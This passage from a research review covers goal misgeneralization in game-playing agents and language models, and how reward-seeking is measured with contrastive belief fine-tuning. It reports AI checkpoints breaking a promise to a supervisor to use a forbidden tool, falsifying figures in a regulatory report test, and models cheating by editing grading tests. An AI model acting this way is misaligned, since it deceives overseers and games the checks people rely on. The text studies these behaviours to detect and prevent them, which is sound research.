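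The built-in opponent follows the height of the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded every tenth one. In those frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996, so the two are almost perfectly confounded. The ball also flickers on the screen, which the researchers think may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

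Researchers noticed the shortcut in a type of agent whose decisions people can read. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and chooses an action using a decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

To find out whether ordinary deep networks did the same, the researchers hid the opponent's paddle but let the opponent keep playing. The scores of both types of agent fell to about the level of random play. One weakness of this test is that a screen with only one paddle is unfamiliar, which alone might confuse an agent.

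*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of Atari games modified by overwriting values in their memory while they run. Its version of Pong is a cleaner intervention. The opponent freezes after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it back. Everything remains visible, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the approaching ball is. The average score of agents trained on the original game fell from 16.0 to −12.6, compared with −20.1 for random play. Agents trained on the modified game from the start scored 18.1, so the modified game is not too hard to learn.

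The drop would be hard to interpret without this last comparison, as another game in the collection, Kangaroo, shows. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. Removing the monkeys and other dangers raised the average human score from 2,344 to 12,200 but lowered the agents' score from 1,838 to 0. But agents trained on the safe version also scored 0. The original game gives points for punching monkeys, and the agents had never learned to collect the reward for reaching the joey, so removing the monkeys took away their source of points. The agents had been doing what the reward encouraged, so this is not a case of learning a proxy despite a correct reward.

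Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the Pong test with agents from six training algorithms:

| Algorithm | Original game | Opponent frozen |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The IMPALA agents' score fell only a little, and the 95% confidence intervals for their two scores overlap (7 to 11 and 1 to 10). So agents often learn the shortcut, but not always. The IMPALA agents differed from most of the others in both network and training algorithm, so it's unclear which of the two helped.

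Blüml and colleagues chose changes that should make a game easier or leave it equally hard, because an agent's score might drop in a harder game only because the game is harder. To check their choices, they had people practise one of 15 games, including Pong, and then play a modified version. On average, people improved in every game except Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

### Does the Pong agent have a wrong goal?

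The studies of Pong treat the shortcut as misalignment. *HackAtari* says that the agents learn to follow the opponent instead of the ball, which sounds like a wrong goal. But Blüml and colleagues also say that an agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. In that case, the agent may have the goal its designers intended and only be wrong about where the ball is.

The way agents win points supports this interpretation. According to Delfosse and colleagues, a player has to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels of a 16-pixel paddle to produce a steep shot that is likely to beat the opponent, which easily returns flat shots. An agent that only aimed to stay level with the opponent would have no reason to hit the ball with its paddle's edge, yet agents that win by 16 points or more must do something like this regularly. This evidence is not conclusive, because the opponent's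 delay might happen to put an agent that follows it in a good position.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents with no access to the opponent's position. These agents scored 17.5 in the original game, against 17.2 for similar agents with access, and they could still play when the opponent was hidden. Agents can therefore play well using the ball alone. But this doesn't show which goal the other agents learned, because removing the opponent's position from training also prevents an agent from learning to value being level with the opponent.

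The Pong result may therefore not be evidence of a wrong goal. It is good evidence that an agent can score highly while relying on information that will later become unreliable. This is also a serious problem, but it might need a different remedy. An agent that relies on a poor cue needs better information or a reason to use it, whereas an agent with a wrong goal might not change its behaviour even if it knew exactly where the ball was.

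A further test could use the original game, where nothing is unfamiliar to the agent. After a steep shot, the ball's height keeps changing until it arrives. An agent that wants to return the ball has a reason to move early to where it will arrive, even if it predicts that point from the opponent's movement. An agent that wants to be level with the opponent should stay level until the ball arrives. The experimenter could select shots where these predictions differ clearly and record the height of the agent's paddle at each step. If the agent regularly moves ahead of the opponent in the right direction, its goal probably concerns the ball. If it only follows the opponent, it may value being level with the opponent or may have a habit of moving towards the opponent's height. This result would be less informative, because following the opponent is also a crude but workable way to track the ball.

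The experimenter could then freeze the opponent and display the ball in every frame. If the agent's paddle then moves towards the ball, the agent was probably using the opponent as a substitute for information it lacked. If the paddle's movement doesn't change, the agent's goal may still be to return the ball, but it may have learned to ignore the better cue.

### Why importance maps missed the shortcut

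Before they hid the opponent, Delfosse and colleagues examined the deep agents with importance maps, which are similar to the attribution maps for CoinRun. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looked reassuring, because a good player has to watch the ball and hit it past the opponent. The agents relied on the opponent's paddle, but its appearance in the maps could be explained by good play.

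A saliency map shows which parts of the image matter to the network, but not what the network uses them for. In Pong, for example, the network might use the ball's horizontal position to decide when to move and the opponent's paddle to decide where. The same pixels show both the ball's horizontal and vertical position, so highlighting them doesn't show which one the network uses.

Even if the agent does use the height of the ball, it may not use it enough. Suppose an agent moves the centre of its paddle to the height

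h = w × o + (1 − w) × b

where o is the height of the opponent's paddle, b is the height of the ball and w is a weight between 0 and 1. In ordinary play, o and b are nearly equal, so h is close to b whatever the weight. The agent plays equally well with w = 0, when it uses only the ball, and with w = 1, when it uses only the opponent.

If w = 0.5, a small change in either height has the same effect on h, so a map based on such changes would give the ball and the opponent equal importance. If the opponent freezes 40 pixels away from the height at which the ball arrives, the agent's paddle will be 0.5 × 40 = 20 pixels off. A paddle 16 pixels tall can be off by only about 8 pixels, so the agent misses. To catch this ball, the agent would need a w of 0.2 or less, which would make the ball at least four times as important as the opponent.

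An agent can therefore give real weight to the ball and still fail completely once the cues disagree. The map describes how the network responds to small changes in images where the cues agree, whereas a decoupling test measures what it does when they are far apart.

The direction of an effect can also be hard to interpret. On the maps that Langosco and colleagues made for CoinRun, deadly buzzsaws sometimes appeared to increase the critic's estimate of future reward, so the researchers looked only at the strength of the effects.

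The decision tree was more useful because it showed which quantities its agent compares, but it described only that agent. An intervention on the game, chosen based on the tree, exposed the same weakness in the deep networks.

### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in a maze given to GPT-OSS-20B, the language model whose representation of location they had decoded from its activations. The model receives the maze as a grid of text symbols and chooses one move at a time. In the original maze, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the model has to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door and left the key where it was.

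The model still took the key in 17% of runs. On average, 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key effectively distracts the model, even when the model doesn't collect it.

The two figures partly measure the same thing, because a run that leaves the best route to fetch the key also adds non-optimal moves towards it. The 75% is also hard to interpret without a comparison, and they report none for this maze. If most side passages led towards the key, most non-optimal moves would go that way even if the key had no effect. The number of non-optimal moves is also small. If a run takes ten steps, for example, 100 runs contain only about 28.

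Another of their mazes does have a matched version without a key. It has two equally short routes to the goal, with the key on one of them. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. With about 100 runs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so this is well above the 50% expected if the model would otherwise choose each route equally often. But the model might prefer that route anyway, perhaps because it tends to try one direction first. The researchers could settle this by counting how often the model crosses the same square in the version without a key. They instead report that the routes with and without the key often differed, and that the success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

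Taking the key in this maze has no downside, so it isn't evidence of a wrong goal. Someone who cared only about reaching the exit might also pick up a key on the way, in case it was useful. The maze without a door is the better test because the model had been told to use as few steps as possible and sometimes made a detour anyway.

There is little reason to think the model values keys for their own sake, since it left the key alone in 83% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned from its general training to associate keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association. It may pick up the key out of habit, or because it infers, reasonably but wrongly, that there is a lock somewhere, as there usually is in a puzzle with a key. Their prompt may have encouraged this inference. Even in the maze without a door, the prompt contained an explanation of how keys and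 doors work, an instruction to pick up the key before trying to open a door, and an example grid with both.

A language model is easier to test on this point than the game-playing agents because the experimenter can simply tell it that the key is useless. The following changes would separate the explanations, provided that the maze and the position of the key stay the same:

| Change | If the model thinks it may need the key | If the word "key" triggers a habit | If the model values keys |
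|---|---|---|---|
| State that there is no door and the key does nothing | It stops taking the key | It may still take it | It still takes it |
| Replace the key with a symbol described as decoration | It ignores the symbol | It ignores the symbol | It ignores the symbol |
| State that the key does nothing, and make the detour much longer | It ignores the key | It probably gives up or turns back | It may still fetch it |

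The decorative symbol provides the missing baseline for how often the model wanders onto that square by accident.

Decoding the model's map, as the researchers did, could also help. In their ordinary mazes, an average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the decoded map, which suggests that many mistakes came from errors in the model's map rather than from a different goal. One could train the same kind of classifier to detect doors and apply it to the runs where the model fetches the useless key. If the decoded map contains a door that isn't there, the model probably took the key to open that door.

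## Varying how often the goals come apart during training

A decoupling test on one agent can show that it ignores a moved coin, but not why. Its network might be unable to learn to fetch coins from unusual places, or the test levels might be too hard for any agent. To find out, an experimenter can train a series of agents by the same method, moving the coin in a larger share of the training levels for each one, and then give them all the same test. If the agents start to fetch coins as the share rises, the confounding in the training data probably caused the first agent's failure, because little else differed. The series also shows how often the coin must be moved during training before agents stop following the proxy.

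Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin was placed at random in CoinRun's training levels. Doing so in only 2% of the levels made agents far less likely to run past the coin in the test, and larger shares helped more. The levels had always varied in layout and obstacles, but that had not helped because the coin was still always at the end.

The coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, but an agent that ignored it and headed right missed the reward in only about 1% of all training levels. Going by the baseline of Armstrong and colleagues, such an agent touches about 55% of randomly placed coins by accident.

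These agents have already seen levels with moved coins, so for them the test shows whether rare experience with moved coins can outweigh much more frequent experience with coins at the end.

### How far the cheese moves

In the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese confined to regions between 1 and 16 squares wide, then tested them all with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with wider regions succeeded more often, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

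The behavior of the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied seems at odds with the CoinRun result. The cheese was away from the corner square in most of its training mazes, which is far more than 2%, but the mouse still missed the cheese in over a quarter of the test mazes where it had to choose between cheese and corner. However, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares during training, so a mouse could do well by heading for that area and then looking for cheese. Training in those mazes penalized the goal "go to the corner square" but not "go to the top right, then get the cheese".

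Training on a level can only remove proxies that do badly in that level, so it matters which levels reward the intended goal but not the proxy, as well as how often they appear. In CoinRun, the 2% of training levels with randomly placed coins covered the same range of coin positions as the test.

Shah and colleagues found that the coin does not always have to move far, though. In their version of CoinRun, placing it within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to learn to fetch it elsewhere. The agent's view may explain the difference from the maze. The image in CoinRun is centred on the character, so a coin near the end looks much like a coin in the middle. The mouse sees the whole maze from a fixed viewpoint, so cheese in the bottom left appears in a part of the image where the mouse never saw it in training. Centring the maze image on the mouse and repeating the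 series would test this guess.

### From one level in 100,000 to one in ten

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller proportions of distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward, in three grid worlds. They wrote one program that generates levels where the intended goal and the proxy mostly agree, and another that generates mostly distinguishing levels. They mixed the two in fixed proportions so that the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents with 0% and 100% for comparison.

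| World | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed to remove the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

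The last column is for ordinary training, which keeps drawing new levels from the same mixture. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels than these, agents did well in the usual levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills. Some test levels have no solution, so the agents trained only on distinguishing levels serve as an upper reference point.

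The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these worlds, so it is not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues tried no share between 0% and 2% in CoinRun.

The dish may have been easier to unlearn than the corner because the corner never moves, so a mouse can learn to reach it without looking for any object, whereas it has to find a dish in much the same way as it finds cheese. Switching from one object to another may be a smaller change to the network than starting to look for an object at all. In the world with keys and chests, the agent has to learn that there can be more keys than it needs, which the usual levels never require.

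A threshold also makes the change look more sudden than it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent per setting on 122 levels with the same walls and starting square but the cheese in different places, and mapped the agent's average return for each place. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, the agent succeeded with the cheese in more and more places. An average score alone would not show this, since a score of 50% could come from an agent that always succeeds in half the places or from one that succeeds half the time everywhere.

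### How little the proxy costs in training

Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues explains why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. Scale the rewards so that every return lies between 0 and 1. A share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, meaning that some best policy for the proxy loses more than C there, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, when people put the agent to use, the share of C-distinguishing levels is a larger number, β. Training is imperfect and may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. The theorem states that if

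α ≤ ε

then at least one of the policies that training may produce pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than βC.

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy in every level and, in each C-distinguishing level, does so in a way that loses more than C. In non-distinguishing levels, it earns the maximum by definition. In C-distinguishing levels, it earns at least 0 and the best policy earns at most 1, so its average training return is at most α below the best. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels and nothing in the rest.

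If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training. If every deployment level is distinguishing and C is 0.5, it loses more than 0.5 in deployment, more than half the highest possible return.

Suppose the best policy earns 0.8 in every level, and the proxy-following policy earns 0.8 in ordinary levels but 0.2 in distinguishing ones. The proxy-following policy's average training return is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.794. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.3 across episodes, the shortfall of 0.006 equals two standard errors only after about 10,000 episodes. In deployment, the proxy-following policy's average return falls from about 0.8 to 0.2. An experimenter who can recognize the distinguishing levels should therefore score them separately, because the difference there is 0.6, which is large enough to detect in a handful of levels.

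The theorem shows only that training may produce such a policy. It leaves out the inductive biases that make some policies more likely than others, so the experiments are needed to test whether real training produces it. In two of the three worlds, agents still followed the proxy when doing so lowered their reward in several out of every hundred levels, so the danger isn't limited to tiny shares of such levels.

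### Agents that learn the proxy first

The result of a test can also depend on how long the agent has trained. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a mouse with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere at random in the rest. Heading for the corner was therefore an unreliable way to reach the cheese from the start, but the mouse still learned this proxy first. Early on, it moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. A decoupling test in the middle phase would have shown the mouse heading for the corner.

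Their theory describes an idealized learner that weighs a policy's performance against its complexity. The regret G of a policy is how much less it earns on average than the best policy. After n episodes, and leaving out smaller terms, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n

where λ measures the policy's complexity. (It is a property of the geometry of the regret function around that policy.) The first term grows faster than the second, so the learner starts with simple policies that have high regret and moves to complex ones with low regret. In the experiment, regret fell in sharp steps while the estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts.

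The formula also suggests how the share of distinguishing levels and the length of training might trade off. Take the policy above that loses 0.6 in each distinguishing level, so that G = 0.6α, and compare it with a policy that has no regret but whose λ is higher by 10, a number chosen only for illustration. The learner switches to the intended goal when 0.6αn exceeds 10 log n:

| Share of distinguishing levels | Regret of the proxy-following policy | Episodes before the learner switches |
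|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | About 1,200 |
| 1% | 0.006 | About 16,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0006 | About 200,000 |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

Each tenfold cut in the share requires roughly 13 times as many episodes. Real training probably isn't this dependable. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for substantially longer in the world with the dish, the agents became only slightly more robust. But the table shows why a share like 2% is hard to interpret without knowing how long training lasted.

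### Searching for levels the agent gets wrong

A training method can look for levels where the agent does badly and use them more often, instead of fixing the share of each kind of level in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an objective called minimax expected regret. An imaginary adversary sees the agent's policy and chooses the mixture of levels that gives the agent the highest average regret. Training then looks for the policy with the lowest average regret under its own worst mixture.

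Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the best on this objective also earns within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mixture of available levels there. This holds because, if the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret under every mixture. A policy within ε of that one on this objective has a regret of at most ε under the worst mixture, and therefore under every other mixture, including the one in deployment. The policy that lost only 0.006 in ordinary training would do badly on this objective, with a regret of 0.6, because the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels.

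The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose a coin lies behind one of two closed doors and the agent can open only one. Any policy then has an expected regret of at least 0.5 in the worst case, so the objective doesn't reward reducing regret below 0.5 in other levels, including those where the coin is in plain sight. This problem applies to games like CoinRun, where part of the level is off the screen.

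It also matters that the adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizing the agent's return. Returns are lowest in levels where a wall cuts off the cheese. Every policy scores zero there, so an agent would learn nothing about its goal from training on them. Regret is also zero in those levels, so choosing them does not help the adversary maximize it.

Practical methods approximate this adversary by storing levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and training the agent on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods. Prioritized level replay finds levels by drawing them from the original mixture, and ACCEL also makes small random changes to levels it has already stored. They paired each method with two ways of estimating regret. One calculates the best possible return exactly by solving the level, which is feasible only because these worlds are simple. The other uses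 the highest return the agent has achieved in that level instead.

In the world with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods removed the proxy when 1% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. Ordinary training failed at that share. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

The other estimate of regret can be too low. If a mouse always walks to the corner and has never reached the cheese in a particular level, its highest return and its current return there are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret may be close to 1. The method therefore misses the levels it is supposed to find, unless the mouse has reached the cheese there by chance. With keys and chests, a chance success is especially unlikely because distinguishing levels contain only three chests. ACCEL with this estimate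 did worse in that environment than ordinary training.

All of these methods except ACCEL with exact regret also struggled when distinguishing levels were too rare to find. When the share is zero, there are no distinguishing levels to replay. ACCEL can still succeed if its random changes can turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The researchers deliberately ruled out such changes in the main experiments, but in a further experiment, a version of ACCEL that allowed them prevented misgeneralization even when the share started at zero.

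An advantage of this method over moving the coin by hand is that nobody has to identify the proxy in advance. The designer still has to supply a simulator that can produce levels where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behavior, and a reward that is correct in those levels. This is easy for cheese in a maze but could be hard for a task with unusual cases that nobody considered when writing the reward.

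### A goal that no training level penalizes

Distinguishing levels remove a proxy because an agent that pursues it there gets less reward. They cannot remove the goal of getting reward in this way, because pursuing that goal never reduces reward in training, however varied the levels are. An agent with this goal would fetch the coin wherever it was, as long as coins were rewarded.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines reward-seeking as actively reasoning about what would lead to high reward and acting accordingly. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward through actions its designers didn't intend, whether or not it thinks about reward. Meinke's example of reward hacking without reward-seeking is a game-playing agent that steers a boat in circles and has no concept of a reward model. The agents in CoinRun and the mazes presumably lack that concept too, so reward-seeking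 is mainly a concern for language models, which can reason about how someone will grade them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that tracking the grader is a reliable way for such a model to earn reward under almost any reward function.

Training could encourage such a habit without anyone intending it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

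A trait can spread during training even if it isn't rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated training in which reward depended only on an action's quality, and varied how strongly another trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If no action had the trait at the start, training could not introduce it.

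*Physics of RL*, a forum post, puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and offers a simple model of why. In each environment, the model's expected reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability that it reasons about reward, s is what it earns on average when it does, and l is what it earns when it relies on skills specific to that environment.

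Suppose a model reasons about reward in one attempt out of 1,000, and doing so earns it a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.5. If it trains on a single task, its task-specific skills may raise the reward it earns without this habit from 0.5 to 0.6 before the habit has spread, after which the habit has no advantage. If the same amount of training covers 100 tasks, each set of task-specific skills gets a hundredth of the practice, but every task reinforces the habit, provided it carries over between tasks. In the post's simulations, the rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments it takes for the habit to become dominant.

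This assumes that reward-seeking earns more on average at the start and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. The post calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic, such as classifying every attempt as either reward-seeking or not. A reader pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over well between environments without being reward-seeking, and the same could be true of an honest attempt to do what the user asked. So variety may favour general strategies without favouring reward-seeking in particular.

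To detect a model that has learned to seek reward, the experimenter has to separate the reward from the intended goal, for example by changing what the model believes its grader wants. Moving objects about would not expose such a model. Theorem 2 would not help either, because a skilled reward-seeker has no regret in any level where the reward matches the intended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* changes these beliefs in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate its result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

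## Tests on language models

A language model trained by reinforcement learning might learn the goal "do what the user asked" or the goal "do what the grader rewards". The grader is the system or person that scores the model's output, such as a program that runs tests on the code the model writes. The two goals lead to different outputs only when the model believes that its grader rewards something its users or designers don't want, so a decoupling test has to change what the model believes about its grader.

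Changing only the task can reveal simpler proxies. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables before it answered. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when an expression had no unknowns, Gopher often asked a needless question first, such as what 6 was, although the prompt told it to give the answer once it knew every variable.

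In all ten examples, a question came before the answer, so the examples fit both "find out what you need, then answer" and "ask something, then answer". The sums with one and three unknowns serve as controls, showing that Gopher had not just learned to ask two questions. Shah and colleagues count Gopher's behavior as goal misgeneralization. Habit seems at least as good an explanation, as it did for the useless key in GPT-OSS-20B's maze, because a language model tends to continue a pattern it has just seen ten times.

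A test like this can't expose a model that follows its grader, because such a model would answer the sum directly if it expected a reward for doing so.

### Why claims in the prompt are unreliable

The easiest way to change a model's belief about its grader is to describe the grader in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and returned 4.

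The model in this case could have responded to the metadata for other reasons, and a different model might have ignored it. These tests rely on claims that are false and often strange, so a model may not believe them. It may also recognize the conflict between grader and user as a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the team's full paper, shows how fragile the results can be. The researchers stated in the prompt that the grader preferred one coding style and another party preferred the opposite, then swapped the preferences. In two comparisons, GPT-5.5 leaned towards the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points. When they added one line naming a made-up "meta task", which encourages a model to think about whether it is in a test, GPT-5.5 leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

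With these prompts, the researchers also found no consistent rise in reward-seeking during o3's training. They count this against the prompts because they expected a rise and found one by another method. That argument would be circular on its own, since they were trying to establish the rise. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is a better reason to distrust the prompts, because a line with no information about the grader's preferences should not change whom the model tries to please. The late version of o3 was also worse at following unrelated instructions in a prompt, which would weaken its response to any stated preference.

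### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore instil the belief by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on thousands of documents written by another language model. These documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, treat an invented fact as true. They describe what each party prefers but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, because the fine-tuned model might otherwise just copy that behaviour.

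Most of the invented preferences concern coding style. One is whether to build a Python list with a list comprehension, a compact expression, or with an explicit loop. Others are whether to use single or double quotation marks and which of two ways to handle errors. None of these choices affects whether the code is correct, so a model's preference probably reflects habit or an attempt to please someone.

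Instilling one belief would not be enough to show whom a model is trying to please. If the documents say that the grader rewards comprehensions and the model starts writing them, it may want to please the grader, or it may want to please its users and infer that they like comprehensions too. The team calls this inference belief transfer, and it spoiled their early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about an invented EU regulation that requires comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents named, so the team could not tell from the size of the change whom the model was trying to please.

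The solution is to give another party the opposite preference. In one copy of the model, the documents say that the grader G wants style f and the other party D wants the alternative, ¬f. In a second copy, they say the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half for each party, with nearly equal amounts of text. If R is the share of outputs in which a copy uses style f, then

grader gap = R(G wants f, D wants ¬f) − R(G wants ¬f, D wants f)

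The gap is 1, or 100 percentage points, for a model that always follows the grader and −1 for one that always follows the other party. A model that writes comprehensions out of habit, regardless of what either party prefers, uses them equally often in both copies, so its gap is 0. A model that gives equal weight to both parties' preferences also has a gap of 0. The gap measures how much more weight the model gives the grader than one particular rival, so a small gap does not show that the grader has no influence.

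The team used three rivals: the people who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and the invented EU law. The law is a control, since there is no obvious reason for it to influence a model that is writing code.

### The rise during o3's training

The researchers took four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

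On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one against each of the three rival parties. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* puts the probability of a rise at more than 99.9% for each rival. The gaps between the other parties, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. These gaps are an important control, because they should also have grown if the late checkpoint had simply become better at absorbing documents.

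The rise was clear in short Python problems, but in coding tasks built around an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users more likely fell than rose. The probabilities account only for random variation in sampling from these particular models. All the checkpoints come from one training run, and another run might have turned out differently.

The team then used the same method to test honesty. The model can finish a coding task only with a tool that requires special rights, and to get those rights it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. In one copy, the documents say that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy, the preferences are swapped.

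| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

Each rate is based on about 300 runs, so the standard errors of the two gaps are roughly 4 and 3 points, and sampling error can't explain the increase from 16 to 78. But each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, and fine-tuning another copy might give a different rate. The researchers checked this by repeating one of their coding-style experiments five times on a smaller model. The final rates differed by only 4 points, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

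The last column is useful when rates are close to 0% or 100% and have little room to move. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so the late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise are 0.87 / 0.13, or 6.7, with one belief and 0.09 / 0.91, or 0.099, with the other. Dividing the first by the second gives 68. For coding styles, the team reports the logarithm of this ratio:

Δ = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

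Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates in the grader gap. The promise-breaking rates give a Δ of 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the fine-tuning as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The opposite belief, that the grader rewards honesty, had a much larger effect. The copy that learned it broke its promise in only 9% of runs, even though leadership now wanted the task finished, so someone who tested only that copy would probably call it trustworthy.

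In one transcript, hand-picked by the researchers, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail unless it finished the task. It made the promise and used the tool anyway. In a second test, where a model has to falsify figures in a regulatory report to succeed, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

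### Does the model side with the grader or just think of it more?

When the models mentioned the documents' contents in their reasoning about the coding tasks, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and hardly ever what users or leadership wanted or what EU law required. Yet the o3 checkpoints could usually say what the grader and the other party each preferred when the researchers asked them directly. In many runs, then, the model may have thought only of the grader, without weighing its preference against the developers'.

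For some purposes this makes no difference. The team defines a reward-seeker by how far its behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, so a model that thinks of its grader whenever it writes code, and acts accordingly, qualifies. But the difference matters for predicting what the model would do if someone reminded it of its developers' wishes. The transcript about the broken promise suggests that it would sometimes follow the grader anyway. To find out how typical that transcript is, one could count how often the model follows the grader in runs where its reasoning mentions both preferences.

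The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often than the early one did. To test whether this explains the rise, the researchers kept only the runs in which the model's reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The average gap still grew, with at least 99.7% probability for each rival. This is reassuring but based on few runs, since on ten of the 14 sets of tasks the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs.

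Code may also bring graders to mind because graders check code, so a model that is better at programming might think more about graders without caring more about reward. The researchers suggest a test in which the grader conflicts with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code, but they haven't run it. The honesty results are harder to explain this way, because keeping a promise is not a matter of programming style.

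### Models with known preferences

To check a new measure on cases where the answer was known, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python problems, every version had gaps in favour of the party it had learned to please. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users.

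On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model had. Training moved the gap towards users on all four sets. The gap therefore showed the direction of the change, but on those three sets it would have been wrong about whom the model preferred, at least if the training worked as intended. This makes the gap more trustworthy for comparing versions of a model than for describing a single version. Documents about one party may be more convincing than documents about another, which would shift the gap for every version but largely cancel out in a comparison.

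A second check used models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where a program scored the answers by running tests, and both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training. They measured the grader gap for comprehensions against loops, averaged over the three rivals:

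| Model | Before training that taught it to cheat | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

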